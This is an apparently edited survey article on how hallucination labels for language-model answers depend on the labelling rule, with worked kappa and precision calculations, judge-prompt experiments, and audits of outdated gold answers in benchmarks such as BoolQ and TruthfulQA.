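The test does not separate a stale answer from an invented one. It applies the label confabulation whether a model answers the Olympics question with "Tokyo" in all eleven wordings or with "Cape Town" in all eleven. Kim and colleagues screened out questions that depend on knowledge from after the cutoff, but they describe this filter as applying to semantic illusions.

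Keeping the wrong answers would help a little, since eleven different cities look more like invention than Tokyo repeated eleven times. But a model can also repeat an invention, so the labeller would still need dated records like those Elbadry and colleagues used.

A faulty reference causes a similar problem. If the reference gives the wrong year for the museum, a model that gives the right year every time is counted as confabulating, and rephrasing the question would not expose the error in the reference. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), which introduced one of the methods that Kim and colleagues re-evaluated, lists several reasons why answers that barely vary can be labelled "hallucination". Some are consistently wrong. For example, a model asked to divide a third by a half instead divides 3 by a half and answers 6 each time. In other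 cases the reference is wrong, or the judge rejects an answer that matches it.

### Fourteen methods re-evaluated

Kim and colleagues then used their labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on short factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA datasets, using two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods received only the original question, not the rephrasings or the labels.

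The team labelled the wrong answers twice, once using instructions that asked only for an answer and once using instructions that also said to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten variants per question, the first scheme gave 36% confabulations, 62% illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty, and the second gave 4%, 64% and 32%. The extra instruction reduced the share of wrong answers counted as hallucinations (confabulations and illusions) from 98% to 68%, although it was not used to produce the original answers.

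Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty. Their average scores follow. A higher score means the method rates the answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

| Label | Score, no invitation | Flagged, no invitation | Score, with invitation | Flagged, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confabulation | 0.54 | 65.8% | 0.42 | 49.6% |
| semantic illusion | 0.43 | 64.4% | 0.42 | 64.1% |
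| expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 77.1% | 0.57 | 69.2% |

Under both schemes, these detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error. When the model was allowed to admit ignorance, they missed on average half of the confabulations that remained. Kim and colleagues conclude that a detector can look good merely by flagging answers that are not hallucinations. However, the share missed varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of between 21 and 34 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any single detector.

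The result is also hard to interpret, because a case can be labelled "expressed uncertainty" on the basis of a reply to a rephrased question, even when the answer the detector scored was a confident "1968". If the detector flagged that answer, it caught an error that the model expresses uncertainty about when the question is rephrased, and most people would call that a success. Showing that detectors respond to admissions of doubt would require separating the original answers that contain an admission from those that do not.

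Other evidence suggests that uncertainty estimates can detect more than whether a model said "I don't know". Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 estimators on three models and removed abstentions from the answers to one set of short factual questions. On that set, all six families of estimators still did better than chance on average. They were much closer to chance on RAGTruth, where a claim counts as an error if the supplied text doesn't support it. An estimator's rank on one task was also a poor predictor of its rank on another, with an average rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13 for the same model.

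The gap is larger for methods that try to correct errors. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Some of this gap is expected because an illusion is by definition an error the model can avoid under slightly different conditions. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that do no rephrasing. The distinction is therefore useful for choosing a remedy, even if some "illusions" reflect lucky guesses.

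The best signal also varied with the label. Doubt expressed in words was the best signal for finding expressed uncertainty and the worst for finding confabulations. Among the uncertainty signals, those from the model's internal activity were best for finding confabulations. These differences would not be visible in most of the papers in the audit, because they report one rate for all errors.

### Wrong answers that admit doubt

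Some benchmarks already use the wording of an answer to separate confident errors from hedged ones. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) collected replies from 17 models to 827 questions in Arabic. Its annotators call any incorrect output an error, but call it a hallucination only if the model presents an unsupported fact as true. If the date is wrong, "The museum opened in 1968" is a hallucination, while "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1968" is only an error. "Many people believe it opened in 1968" is also a hallucination because, under the annotation rules, an appeal to common opinion is not a hedge. Valjakka and colleagues similarly instruct one of their judges to mark vague or non-committal wrong answers as incorrect but not as hallucinations.

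The argument for this rule is that a hedge prompts readers to check the answer. The objection is that "perhaps 1968" still misinforms them, and that a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to add "perhaps" to everything.

Exempting hedged answers from the hallucination label can change many labels. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 24.7% contained a hedge and would drop out of the hallucination count. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the rest (64.0% against 40.2%), but a hedge was only a weak sign of error. The count also depends on which words qualify as hedges. Sadi and colleagues include "I think" and "might" but not "likely", which another team might well include.

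People can apply such rules consistently, though not always at the first attempt. The two raters in Sadi and colleagues' study began with a kappa of 0.498 on hedging, then agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. Their kappa on correctness was 0.853, but both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers when the rules treated them as abstentions, and the team later had to change 247 labels.

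*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) sorts answers into abstentions, hedged answers, confident correct answers and confident wrong ones. Two people labelling a sample of 560 answers agreed with a kappa of 0.913, but the team's rule-based program reached only 0.414 against the final human labels and was poor at recognizing hedges. Its kappa rose to 0.667 when the team merged the categories into two, answers that showed restraint and answers that did not.

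High agreement within each dataset does not make the labels consistent when a developer combines datasets that follow different rules. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for hallucination detectors that pooled HalluScore with another Arabic dataset, HalluTruthQA. Agreement (kappa) was at least 0.94 for every model in HalluScore and 0.92 in HalluTruthQA. But HalluTruthQA counts an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it is incorrect, with no exception for hedging. HalluScore exempts hedged errors and also labels an answer "no hallucination" if the main point is right but a detail is wrong.

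Judging by the published counts, about a third of the training answers (1,600 of 4,705) came from HalluTruthQA, while all the test answers came from HalluScore. The detectors were therefore trained partly on answers labelled under a different rule from the one used to label the test answers. The best AUROC was 0.77. Testing whether the mixture lowered it would require training the same detector with and without the 1,600 HalluTruthQA answers.

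## Experiments that change only the labelling rule

Datasets that follow different labelling rules usually also differ in their questions, models and annotators, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rule. Valjakka and colleagues kept the answers and the judges the same and changed only the instruction. People had already labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, so the team could compare each judge's labels with theirs.

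### The two rules as formulas

Let *a* be an answer, *R* the reference answers supplied with the question, and claims(*a*) the separate claims in the answer. R ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim *c*, and R ⊨ ¬*c* means that the reference contradicts it. A label of 1 is a hallucination. Faithfulness is then

y<sub>faith</sub>(*a*, R) = **1**[ ∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*) : R ⊭ *c* ]

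which is 1 if the reference fails to support at least one claim. Factual correctness is

y<sub>fact</sub>(*a*, R) = **1**[ ∃*c* ∈ claims(*a*) : R ⊨ ¬*c* ∨ (verifiable(*c*) ∧ ¬true(*c*)) ]

which is 1 if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a claim is specific enough to check and turns out to be false. Dates, names and numbers are verifiable in this sense.

Suppose that the invented Harbour Museum opened in 1974 with a single room, and that the reference is just "1974".

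| Answer | y<sub>faith</sub> | y<sub>fact</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| "1974" | 0 | 0 |
| "1968" | 1 | 1 |
| "1974, with fifty rooms" | 1 | 1 |
| "1974, with a single room" | 1 | 0 |

Valjakka and colleagues discuss these four cases, and the rules give different labels only for the last, a correct answer with a true addition. Applied strictly, the formulas also differ in two other cases. "1974, to everyone's delight" adds a claim too vague to check, so it fails only the faithfulness rule. And if the reference wrongly gives 1975, an answer that repeats the error passes only the faithfulness rule. The correct answer, "1974", would then fail both rules, because the second formula counts any conflict with the reference, even when the reference is wrong or out of date.

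### The same judges with a new instruction

The 300 questions came in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers and marked 44.7% of Llama's, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's as hallucinated. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers, and the kappa between the two was 0.808, which gives an idea of how much agreement to hope for from a judge.

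Seven language models then acted as judges. Under the faithfulness prompt, they had to count any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, they had to count a claim only if it conflicted with the reference or the rest of the answer, or if a specific detail was false. This second prompt included an explicit statement that absence from the reference is not contradiction, and five yes-or-no questions to guide the judge.

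The table shows each judge's kappa with the first annotator, under the faithfulness prompt and then under the factual-correctness prompt.

| Judge | Llama-3-8B answers | Gemma-2-9B answers | Mistral-7B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
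| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Agreement rose in 19 of the 21 comparisons. On Llama's 300 answers, where the annotator found 134 hallucinations, GPT-5.4 flagged 243 under the first prompt and 141 under the second. Its false positives fell from 110 to 20, but its false negatives rose from 1 to 13, probably because factual correctness is harder to judge than faithfulness. Judging faithfulness only requires comparing two texts, whereas judging factual correctness also requires knowing whether an addition is true, and the prompt provides only the short reference to check against.

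Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 27 false positives to 17 on the same answers. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the reason. Perhaps GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt literally, while Claude did not count harmless additions that the prompt told it to count. If so, Claude's higher kappa under that prompt would indicate that it followed the instruction less closely.

The gain also depended on how many answers were right. For GPT-5-mini judging Llama's answers, kappa rose from 0.448 to 0.805 on TriviaQA but only from 0.714 to 0.821 on HotpotQA. The annotator labelled 72.3% of all HotpotQA answers as hallucinated, compared with 30.3% for TriviaQA. The two rules can give different labels only to right answers, so a smaller gain is expected when fewer answers are right. The pattern did not hold for Mistral's answers, where the gain on HotpotQA was also large.

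Llama-3-8B was the exception among the judges. On Mistral's answers, the factual-correctness prompt cut its false positives from 65 to 2 but raised its false negatives from 43 to 117, and it flagged only 38 of 300 answers. It could apply the new rule in simple cases, since it had passed all six simple tests, including one with a correct answer that added a true detail. Perhaps it often failed to detect that a specific detail was false and so did not flag the answer.

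### A kappa close to zero

GPT-5.4's result as a judge of Mistral's answers under the faithfulness prompt is the most extreme in the study. The annotator labelled 153 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 flagged all of those and another 144.

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: hallucinated | 153 | 0 | 153 |
| Annotator: acceptable | 144 | 3 | 147 |
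| Total | 297 | 3 | 300 |

They agreed on 153 + 3 = 156 answers, so raw agreement is 156/300 = 0.52. For chance agreement, the annotator used the label "hallucinated" 51% of the time and the judge 99% of the time:

P<sub>e</sub> = (0.51 × 0.99) + (0.49 × 0.01) = 0.5049 + 0.0049 = 0.5098

κ = (0.52 − 0.5098) / (1 − 0.5098) = 0.0102 / 0.4902 ≈ 0.021

A program that labelled every answer a hallucination would have a raw agreement of 0.51 and a kappa of 0.

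Labels like these make almost any detector look precise. Only three answers are labelled "acceptable", so a detector that flags 100 answers has a measured precision of at least 0.97, even if the annotator accepted all 100.

More generally, let *p* be a detector's precision according to the human labels. Let *α* be the share of acceptable answers that the judge labels hallucinated, and *β* the share of hallucinated answers that it labels acceptable. If the detector is no more likely to flag mislabelled answers than others of the same kind, then

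measured precision = *p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*

For GPT-5.4 on Mistral's answers, *α* is 144/147 and *β* is 0 under the faithfulness prompt. Under the factual-correctness prompt, which left 40 false positives and 17 false negatives, *α* is 40/147 and *β* is 17/153.

| Precision by the human labels | Measured, faithfulness prompt | Measured, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
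| 0.51 (random flagging) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, the best and worst possible detectors score two points apart. The second set of labels is imperfect but still distinguishes the two detectors.

The labels affect recall differently. A perfect detector that flagged exactly the 153 human-labelled hallucinations would have a measured recall of 153/297, or 0.52, and an F1 of 0.68. A program that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.995. A useless detector would therefore rank above a perfect one under these labels, though this doesn't show whether real detectors would rank differently under different labels.

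### Rule or wording?

The factual-correctness prompt is longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which might have helped the judge regardless of the rule. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, a structured one for faithfulness and a short one for factual correctness, and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers.

| Prompt | Kappa | False positives | False negatives |
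|---|---|---|---|
| faithfulness, short | 0.409 | 266 | 13 |
| faithfulness, structured | 0.305 | 317 | 15 |
| factual correctness, short | 0.714 | 60 | 67 |
| factual correctness, structured | 0.739 | 56 | 60 |

Changing the rule but not the prompt's structure changed about a third of the labels (29.6% for the short prompts and 34.2% for the structured ones). Adding structure without changing the rule changed 4.3% of labels under factual correctness and 9.9% under faithfulness, where it lowered agreement. An even longer factual-correctness prompt, tested separately, brought no consistent improvement. A short definition can therefore provide most of the gain if it includes one sentence allowing true information that is missing from the reference.

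A further experiment tested whether additions caused the false positives. For example, one answer named Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. The team had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each of the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not change them. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened versions, which left 138 pairs of original and shortened answers. The average answer shrank from 48.4 words to 15.6.

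GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). After shortening, 45 answers went from flagged to accepted and four went the other way. The additions therefore explain more than half of these false positives, but 28 answers were flagged both times and must have been flagged for some other reason. Some of the deleted text was general caveats or remarks about being an AI, rather than true additions in the narrow sense. The factual rule excuses such text because it contains nothing specific enough to be false.

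*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar result for questions with a source text. In its test, a model answered 50 questions under three instructions that differed only in the length they asked for, and a GPT-5.1 judge scored the answers for faithfulness. Length had a large effect on the score. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) proposes eight categories in place of a yes-or-no label, with separate categories for correct answers that contain valid additions and correct answers that contain invalid additions.

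### Word overlap and entailment

ROUGE-L and entailment models have no prompt, so nobody tells them which rule to apply. Their arithmetic still treats additions in a particular way.

Suppose the reference is one word and a correct answer of *n* words contains it. The answer's ROUGE-L precision is 1/*n*, its recall is 1, and its score, which combines them as F1 does, is 2/(*n* + 1). At the common threshold of 0.3, every such answer of six words or more is labelled a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies in twelve words, ending with the expected "1813". The reply scores 2/13, or 0.15, and fails. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes.

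Changing the labelling rule can greatly change a model's measured accuracy on a whole dataset. Janiak and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer questions that people had typed into Google. Its accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE-L with the 0.3 threshold and 39.0% under a GPT-4o-mini judge. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, accuracy rose to 20.9% under ROUGE-L but fell slightly, to 35.8%, under the judge, so most of the apparent improvement came from the change in answer format.

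Three annotators also labelled 200 of the answers. ROUGE-L flagged 95.7% of the answers they labelled as hallucinations, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged had that label, compared with 73.6% for the judge. The team deliberately picked many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers.

Valjakka and colleagues found the opposite error. For each set of answers, they chose the threshold that agreed best with the human labels, which gave values between 0.03 and 0.07. At 0.06, a correct answer to a question with a one-word reference can be up to 32 words long and still pass, but a wrong answer can also pass by sharing a common word or two with a longer reference. On Llama's answers, ROUGE-L then had 15 false positives and 70 false negatives. Its kappa was between 0.40 and 0.48 on the three sets. The threshold therefore determines whether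 ROUGE-L labels too many or too few answers as hallucinated, but ROUGE-L did not come close to the better judges at any threshold in the study.

Like the faithfulness prompt, the entailment model wrongly flagged answers as hallucinations, but it did so even more often. It labelled an answer a hallucination if it gave a probability below 0.5 that the answer followed from the reference. It flagged 155 of the 166 Llama answers that the annotator had accepted and missed one hallucination, for a kappa of 0.053. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40.

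The model is so strict because entailment runs in one direction. "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859" implies "Charles Darwin", but the name alone does not imply the date. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measures this effect on 1,000 questions by pairing the shortest and longest correct answers to each. An entailment model gave the pairs an average probability of only 0.291 over both directions, although both answers contained the expected fact. A labeller that uses a short reference as the premise tests only whether the short answer implies the longer one, which is the direction that fails.

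*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of automatic measures on output from 37 language models. The measures often disagreed with human judgement. Judges based on language models, particularly GPT-4, did best overall.

### One annotator and one rule

Valjakka and colleagues' main results use only the first annotator's human labels. The second annotator disagreed with the first most often on TruthfulQA, where kappa was 0.690. The annotators did not log how often they looked things up. Both accepted an answer that describes a Greek and Roman painting technique called "flesh-toning". That claim is specific enough to need checking, but there is no record of whether either annotator checked it.

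A more basic limit is that the annotators judged factual correctness, and the second prompt gave the judges nearly the same instructions as the annotators, so some of the rise in agreement comes from that overlap. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on the instruction, but it can't show that factual correctness is the better rule. The team doesn't claim that it is, and accepts faithfulness as a proper target for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents. Nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness. If somebody did, many of GPT-5.4's 144 false positives on Mistral's answers might turn out to be correct, and Claude might do worse than GPT-5.4 under the same prompt.

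The answers also cover a narrow range. They are in English, come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, and had a limit of 96 or 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which cut off 258 of them. On complete answers, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude with the factual-correctness prompt had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with the first annotator, almost as high as the second annotator's 0.83. On truncated answers, their kappas were only 0.53 to 0.58, while the second annotator's was 0.75. Among complete answers, the judges' disagreement grew with length, from 4–5% for answers of up to 32 tokens to 18–19% for those of 96 or more. A good judge with the right instruction may therefore be nearly as reliable as a second person on short answers, but the study gives less reason to trust one on the long answers that people often get from newer models.

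### Separate questions about contradiction and unverifiability

A labeller can ask about each kind of error separately instead of choosing one rule. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave six judges one prompt for claims that conflict with known facts and another for invented, unverifiable or exaggerated claims. A claim that is merely hard to verify doesn't count as an error under the first prompt, and a plain factual mistake, such as a wrong date, doesn't count under the second. Five of the judges were decision models, which pick from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each. The sixth was GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model.

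Part of this test comes close to changing only the labelling rule. Both prompts covered the same 153 FAVABench responses in which human annotators had found no factual errors. GPT-6 Sol flagged 48% of these responses when asked about contradictions and 22% when asked about fabrications. On 1,124 error-free responses from a second dataset, it flagged 12% and 7%, respectively. Four of the decision models also flagged fewer responses under the fabrication prompt on both datasets, while one, jev, flagged more.

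The judges here had different information from those in the other experiment, which helps explain why the results seem to conflict. Judges there flagged far fewer answers once they had to look for contradictions and false details, but they had a short reference, and most additions were absent from it. Here they had no reference, so "contradiction" meant a conflict with whatever the judge believed. Some of the judge's beliefs may have been wrong, and some of the annotators' clean responses may have contained errors. A claim's truth can also change over time. The paper illustrates factual contradiction with the claim that 19 EU member states use the euro, which was true until Croatia adopted it in January 2023.

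Liu, Xue and colleagues also tested a faithfulness prompt on RAGTruth, whose annotators also judged responses against the source text. The prompt tells the judge to accept reasonable inferences and reject additions, even true ones. GPT-6 Sol still flagged 28.8% of the responses that the annotators had accepted, and missed only 5.9% of the hallucinated ones. Perplexity's decision model flagged 3.2% and missed 31.5%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, the average of the share of hallucinated responses caught and the share of acceptable ones passed. A judge can therefore be stricter than the human annotators even when both are meant to check faithfulness, so mismatched rules are only one source of false positives. The team tried only one prompt for each question, and other wordings might change these rates.

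With long sources, judges can also be too lenient about absent claims. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven language models checked claims about court decisions. They accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not contain, but only 4.3% of those it refuted. A model has to read the whole decision to establish that it never mentions something, whereas almost any addition to a one-word reference is plainly absent from it.

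## Audits of reference answers that are wrong or out of date

A judge can follow its instructions and still assign the wrong label if the reference answer is wrong. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, includes the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" and lists China as the reference answer. India now has more people. A judge relying on the reference answer will mark "India" as a hallucination and accept "China", which is out of date.

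Both errors also distort the scores of hallucination detectors. A detector that accepts "India" and flags "China" is right both times, but it will be scored as making one false negative and one false positive. Researchers disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination, but few would call "India" one.

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for outdated gold answers in five widely used benchmarks and tests how these answers affect the scores of eight models. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, are GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families.

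### Finding the current answers

To find time-sensitive questions, meaning those whose answers can change, Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify each question three times and took the majority result. Three experts then labelled a sample of 150 questions by hand. The model had flagged every time-sensitive question in the sample, but its reported scores imply that about one in six of the questions it flagged was not time-sensitive.

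An automated system then searched the web for current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. It tried Wikipedia first, which supplied only 22.3% of the answers. For the rest, the system split the question into smaller ones and ran up to 15 Google searches, stopping when a language model classified the collected facts as sufficient. Human reviewers checked 105 of the results and found 89.52% of them accurate, with a kappa of about 0.6.

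Retrieval errors can make the audit overstate or understate the share of outdated gold answers. If the gold answer is still right but the system retrieves a wrong one, the two will usually differ and the audit will count the gold answer as outdated. With about a tenth of the retrieved answers wrong, this could add as much as ten percentage points to the outdated share. The audit could also understate the share, because the prompt used to judge whether the facts were sufficient allowed information "even if the data is not the most recent". Some of the "current" answers may therefore be old themselves, and if one matches an outdated gold answer, the audit will not count that gold answer as outdated.

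The comparison also can't separate a gold answer that has aged from one that was wrong from the start.

### Three measures on ten questions

For each time-sensitive question, let *g* be the gold answer, *c* the current answer from the web and *m* the model's answer. A language model decides whether two answers state the same fact. With *n* questions, the three measures are

Dataset Drift Score = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*g* ≠ *c*]

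Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *g*]

Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*m* = *c*] − (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*m* = *g*]

The drift score is the share of gold answers that differ from the current ones. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong. The alignment gap is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against gold answers.

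Suppose that a model answers ten time-sensitive questions as follows.

| Number of questions | Gold answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | still current | correct |
| 2 | still current | wrong |
| 2 | outdated | the current answer |
| 1 | outdated | the same outdated answer |
| 1 | outdated | matches neither |

Four of the ten gold answers are outdated, so the drift score is 40%. The model gave the current answer to two of those four questions, so the misleading rate is 20%. It matched the current answer on six questions and the gold answer on five, so the alignment gap is 60% − 50% = 10 percentage points.

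None of the three measures reports how often a stale answer passes, which happened once here. But anyone can calculate it, because answers that match both *g* and *c* cancel out of the alignment gap:

stale answers passed = misleading rate − alignment gap

In the example this is 20% − 10% = 10%. The gap can be small even when many labels are wrong. If the model had given two stale answers instead of one, the gap would have been zero even though four of the ten labels were wrong.

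### How much of each benchmark has aged

Jiang and colleagues report that between 24.19% and 63.78% of the gold answers to time-sensitive questions were outdated, depending on the benchmark. Time-sensitive questions make up between 2% and 20% of each benchmark. Multiplying the two percentages for a benchmark gives the outdated share of the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | All questions | Time-sensitive | Reported as outdated, of the time-sensitive questions | Outdated, of all questions |
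|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

Both ends of the reported range, the figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions, are probably mistakes. They match, to two decimal places, the accuracy that the paper reports for Qwen2.5-14B on the same two benchmarks, and they conflict with the paper's other results.

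On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer 77.78% of the time and the gold answer 73.33% of the time. It matched both on 60.67% of the questions, only the current answer on 17.11%, and only the gold answer on 12.66%. The gold and current answers must agree where it matched both and differ where it matched only one, so at least 29.77% of the gold answers (17.11% plus 12.66%) and at most 39.33% (100% minus 60.67%) are outdated.

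The true figure for BoolQ is therefore probably between 30% and 39% of the time-sensitive questions, or 4% to 5% of the whole benchmark. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives at least 35% of the time-sensitive questions, or about 3.6% of the whole benchmark. A few errors by the model that compared the answers could shift these limits slightly, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of more than ten points, because reviewers found the model 97% accurate.

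The corrected figures also weaken the claim that older benchmarks have aged more. Jiang and colleagues contrast BoolQ, which appears to have aged most, with the newer SelfAware. Without the 63.78% figure, BoolQ looks much like TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. SelfAware's figure is lower, but it includes questions from older datasets, so its release date doesn't reliably show how old its answers are.

### Current answers failed and stale answers passed

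The next table gives the misleading rate for two of the models and the share of stale answers passed, calculated with the formula above. All figures are percentages of the time-sensitive questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini: current answers failed | GPT-4o-mini: stale answers passed | Llama-3.1-8B: current answers failed | Llama-3.1-8B: stale answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 19.9 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 15.9 |
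| BoolQ | 17.1 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 20.0 |
| Natural Questions | 24.1 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 23.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| SelfAware | 22.1 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 8.0 |

Outdated gold answers mostly hurt GPT-4o-mini's score, because the model often gave the newer answer. They helped Llama-3.1-8B about as often as they hurt it, and on BoolQ they helped it far more. Nearly 23% of Llama's labels on these Natural Questions items were wrong, but the alignment gap was only 0.1 points because the current answers marked wrong almost cancelled out the outdated answers marked right.

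The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller. Replacing the outdated gold answers would raise GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy by about 3.1 points on TruthfulQA, 1.3 on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA. On BoolQ it would raise GPT-4o-mini by 0.6 points and lower Llama-3.1-8B by 1.7. That 2.3-point change in the gap between the models could reverse a close ranking, but it would not make a poor model score well.

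Detectors may be affected more than these averages suggest, because the wrong labels all fall on one kind of question instead of being spread over the whole dataset, as random errors would be. A developer testing a detector for outdated facts would be using the questions with the least reliable labels.

### Passages that have aged along with the answers

Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that contains the answer, and the passages have aged too. Jiang and colleagues asked the questions with and without them. For GPT-4o-mini, the alignment gap was 4.44 points without the passage and −14.89 with it, so the passage moved the model from favouring current answers to favouring the old gold ones. The gap fell for seven of the eight models, most of all for Ministral-8B (from 4.89 to −15.78), and barely changed for Llama-2-7B.

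The paper concludes that outdated passages pull models towards obsolete answers. That is probably right, but it isn't necessarily a fault in the models. BoolQ is a reading test, and a model judged on faithfulness should answer from the passage even if it is out of date. Updating the gold answer but not the passage would make the benchmark worse for labelling by faithfulness, because answers that the passage supports would be marked wrong.

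### Wrong answers in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has faults besides its age. Bang and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-405B's errors on the most common version of the test, in which each question has one correct option and several incorrect ones. The test calculates the probability the model assigns to the wording of each option and takes the most probable as its answer, rather than asking the model to choose. The team also let the model reply freely and compared those replies with the gold answers.

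More than 200 of the 817 items, about a quarter, were scored as wrong but "could have been factually correct". Bang and colleagues don't report how many gold answers were wrong, and the 200 include items with other problems. Some come from the scoring method, since a model may pick a false option over the true one because of its tone. Others come from ambiguous questions, such as which EU countries have "big" oil reserves.

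Some of TruthfulQA's gold answers are doubtful. According to one, there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but published studies dispute this. According to another, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Thailand decriminalized cannabis after TruthfulQA appeared and later reversed course, so for a time the benchmark marked "Thailand" wrong when it was correct. The question also doesn't specify recreational use, so an answer about medical cannabis could be correct at any date.

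*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* describes a later version of the benchmark that offers only one correct and one incorrect option per question. This stops models from finding the answer by picking the odd one out, but it doesn't update outdated gold answers.

### Keeping the reference up to date

The simplest way to keep a reference answer from going out of date is to put a date in the question. The answer to "What was the most populated country in 2015?" will always be China. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives each question an effective year and web pages that contain the answer, and interprets "to date" as the end of that year, so labellers know which date to apply. But most people who ask about the most populated country want the current answer, and a model can do well on questions about 2015 without knowing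 what has changed since.

Other benchmarks avoid questions whose answers change. SimpleQA, as Bang and colleagues describe it, has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. Its reference answers should therefore rarely go out of date, but it can't measure how a model handles facts that change.

Updating the reference answers lets a test keep questions whose answers change, but it takes continuing work. FreshQA's maintainers review its 600 questions weekly and sort them by whether the answer never changes, changes over several years or changes within a year. RealTimeQA, which drew its questions from the news each week, published regular updates only until December 2023. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the end of those updates to the work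 of doing them by hand.

Maintainers could save effort by first checking the answers that change most often. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) classifies questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate is constant. For example, the answer to "Who leads the medal table?" can change every hour during the Olympics and then stay the same for years, so a fixed review schedule would work poorly for it.

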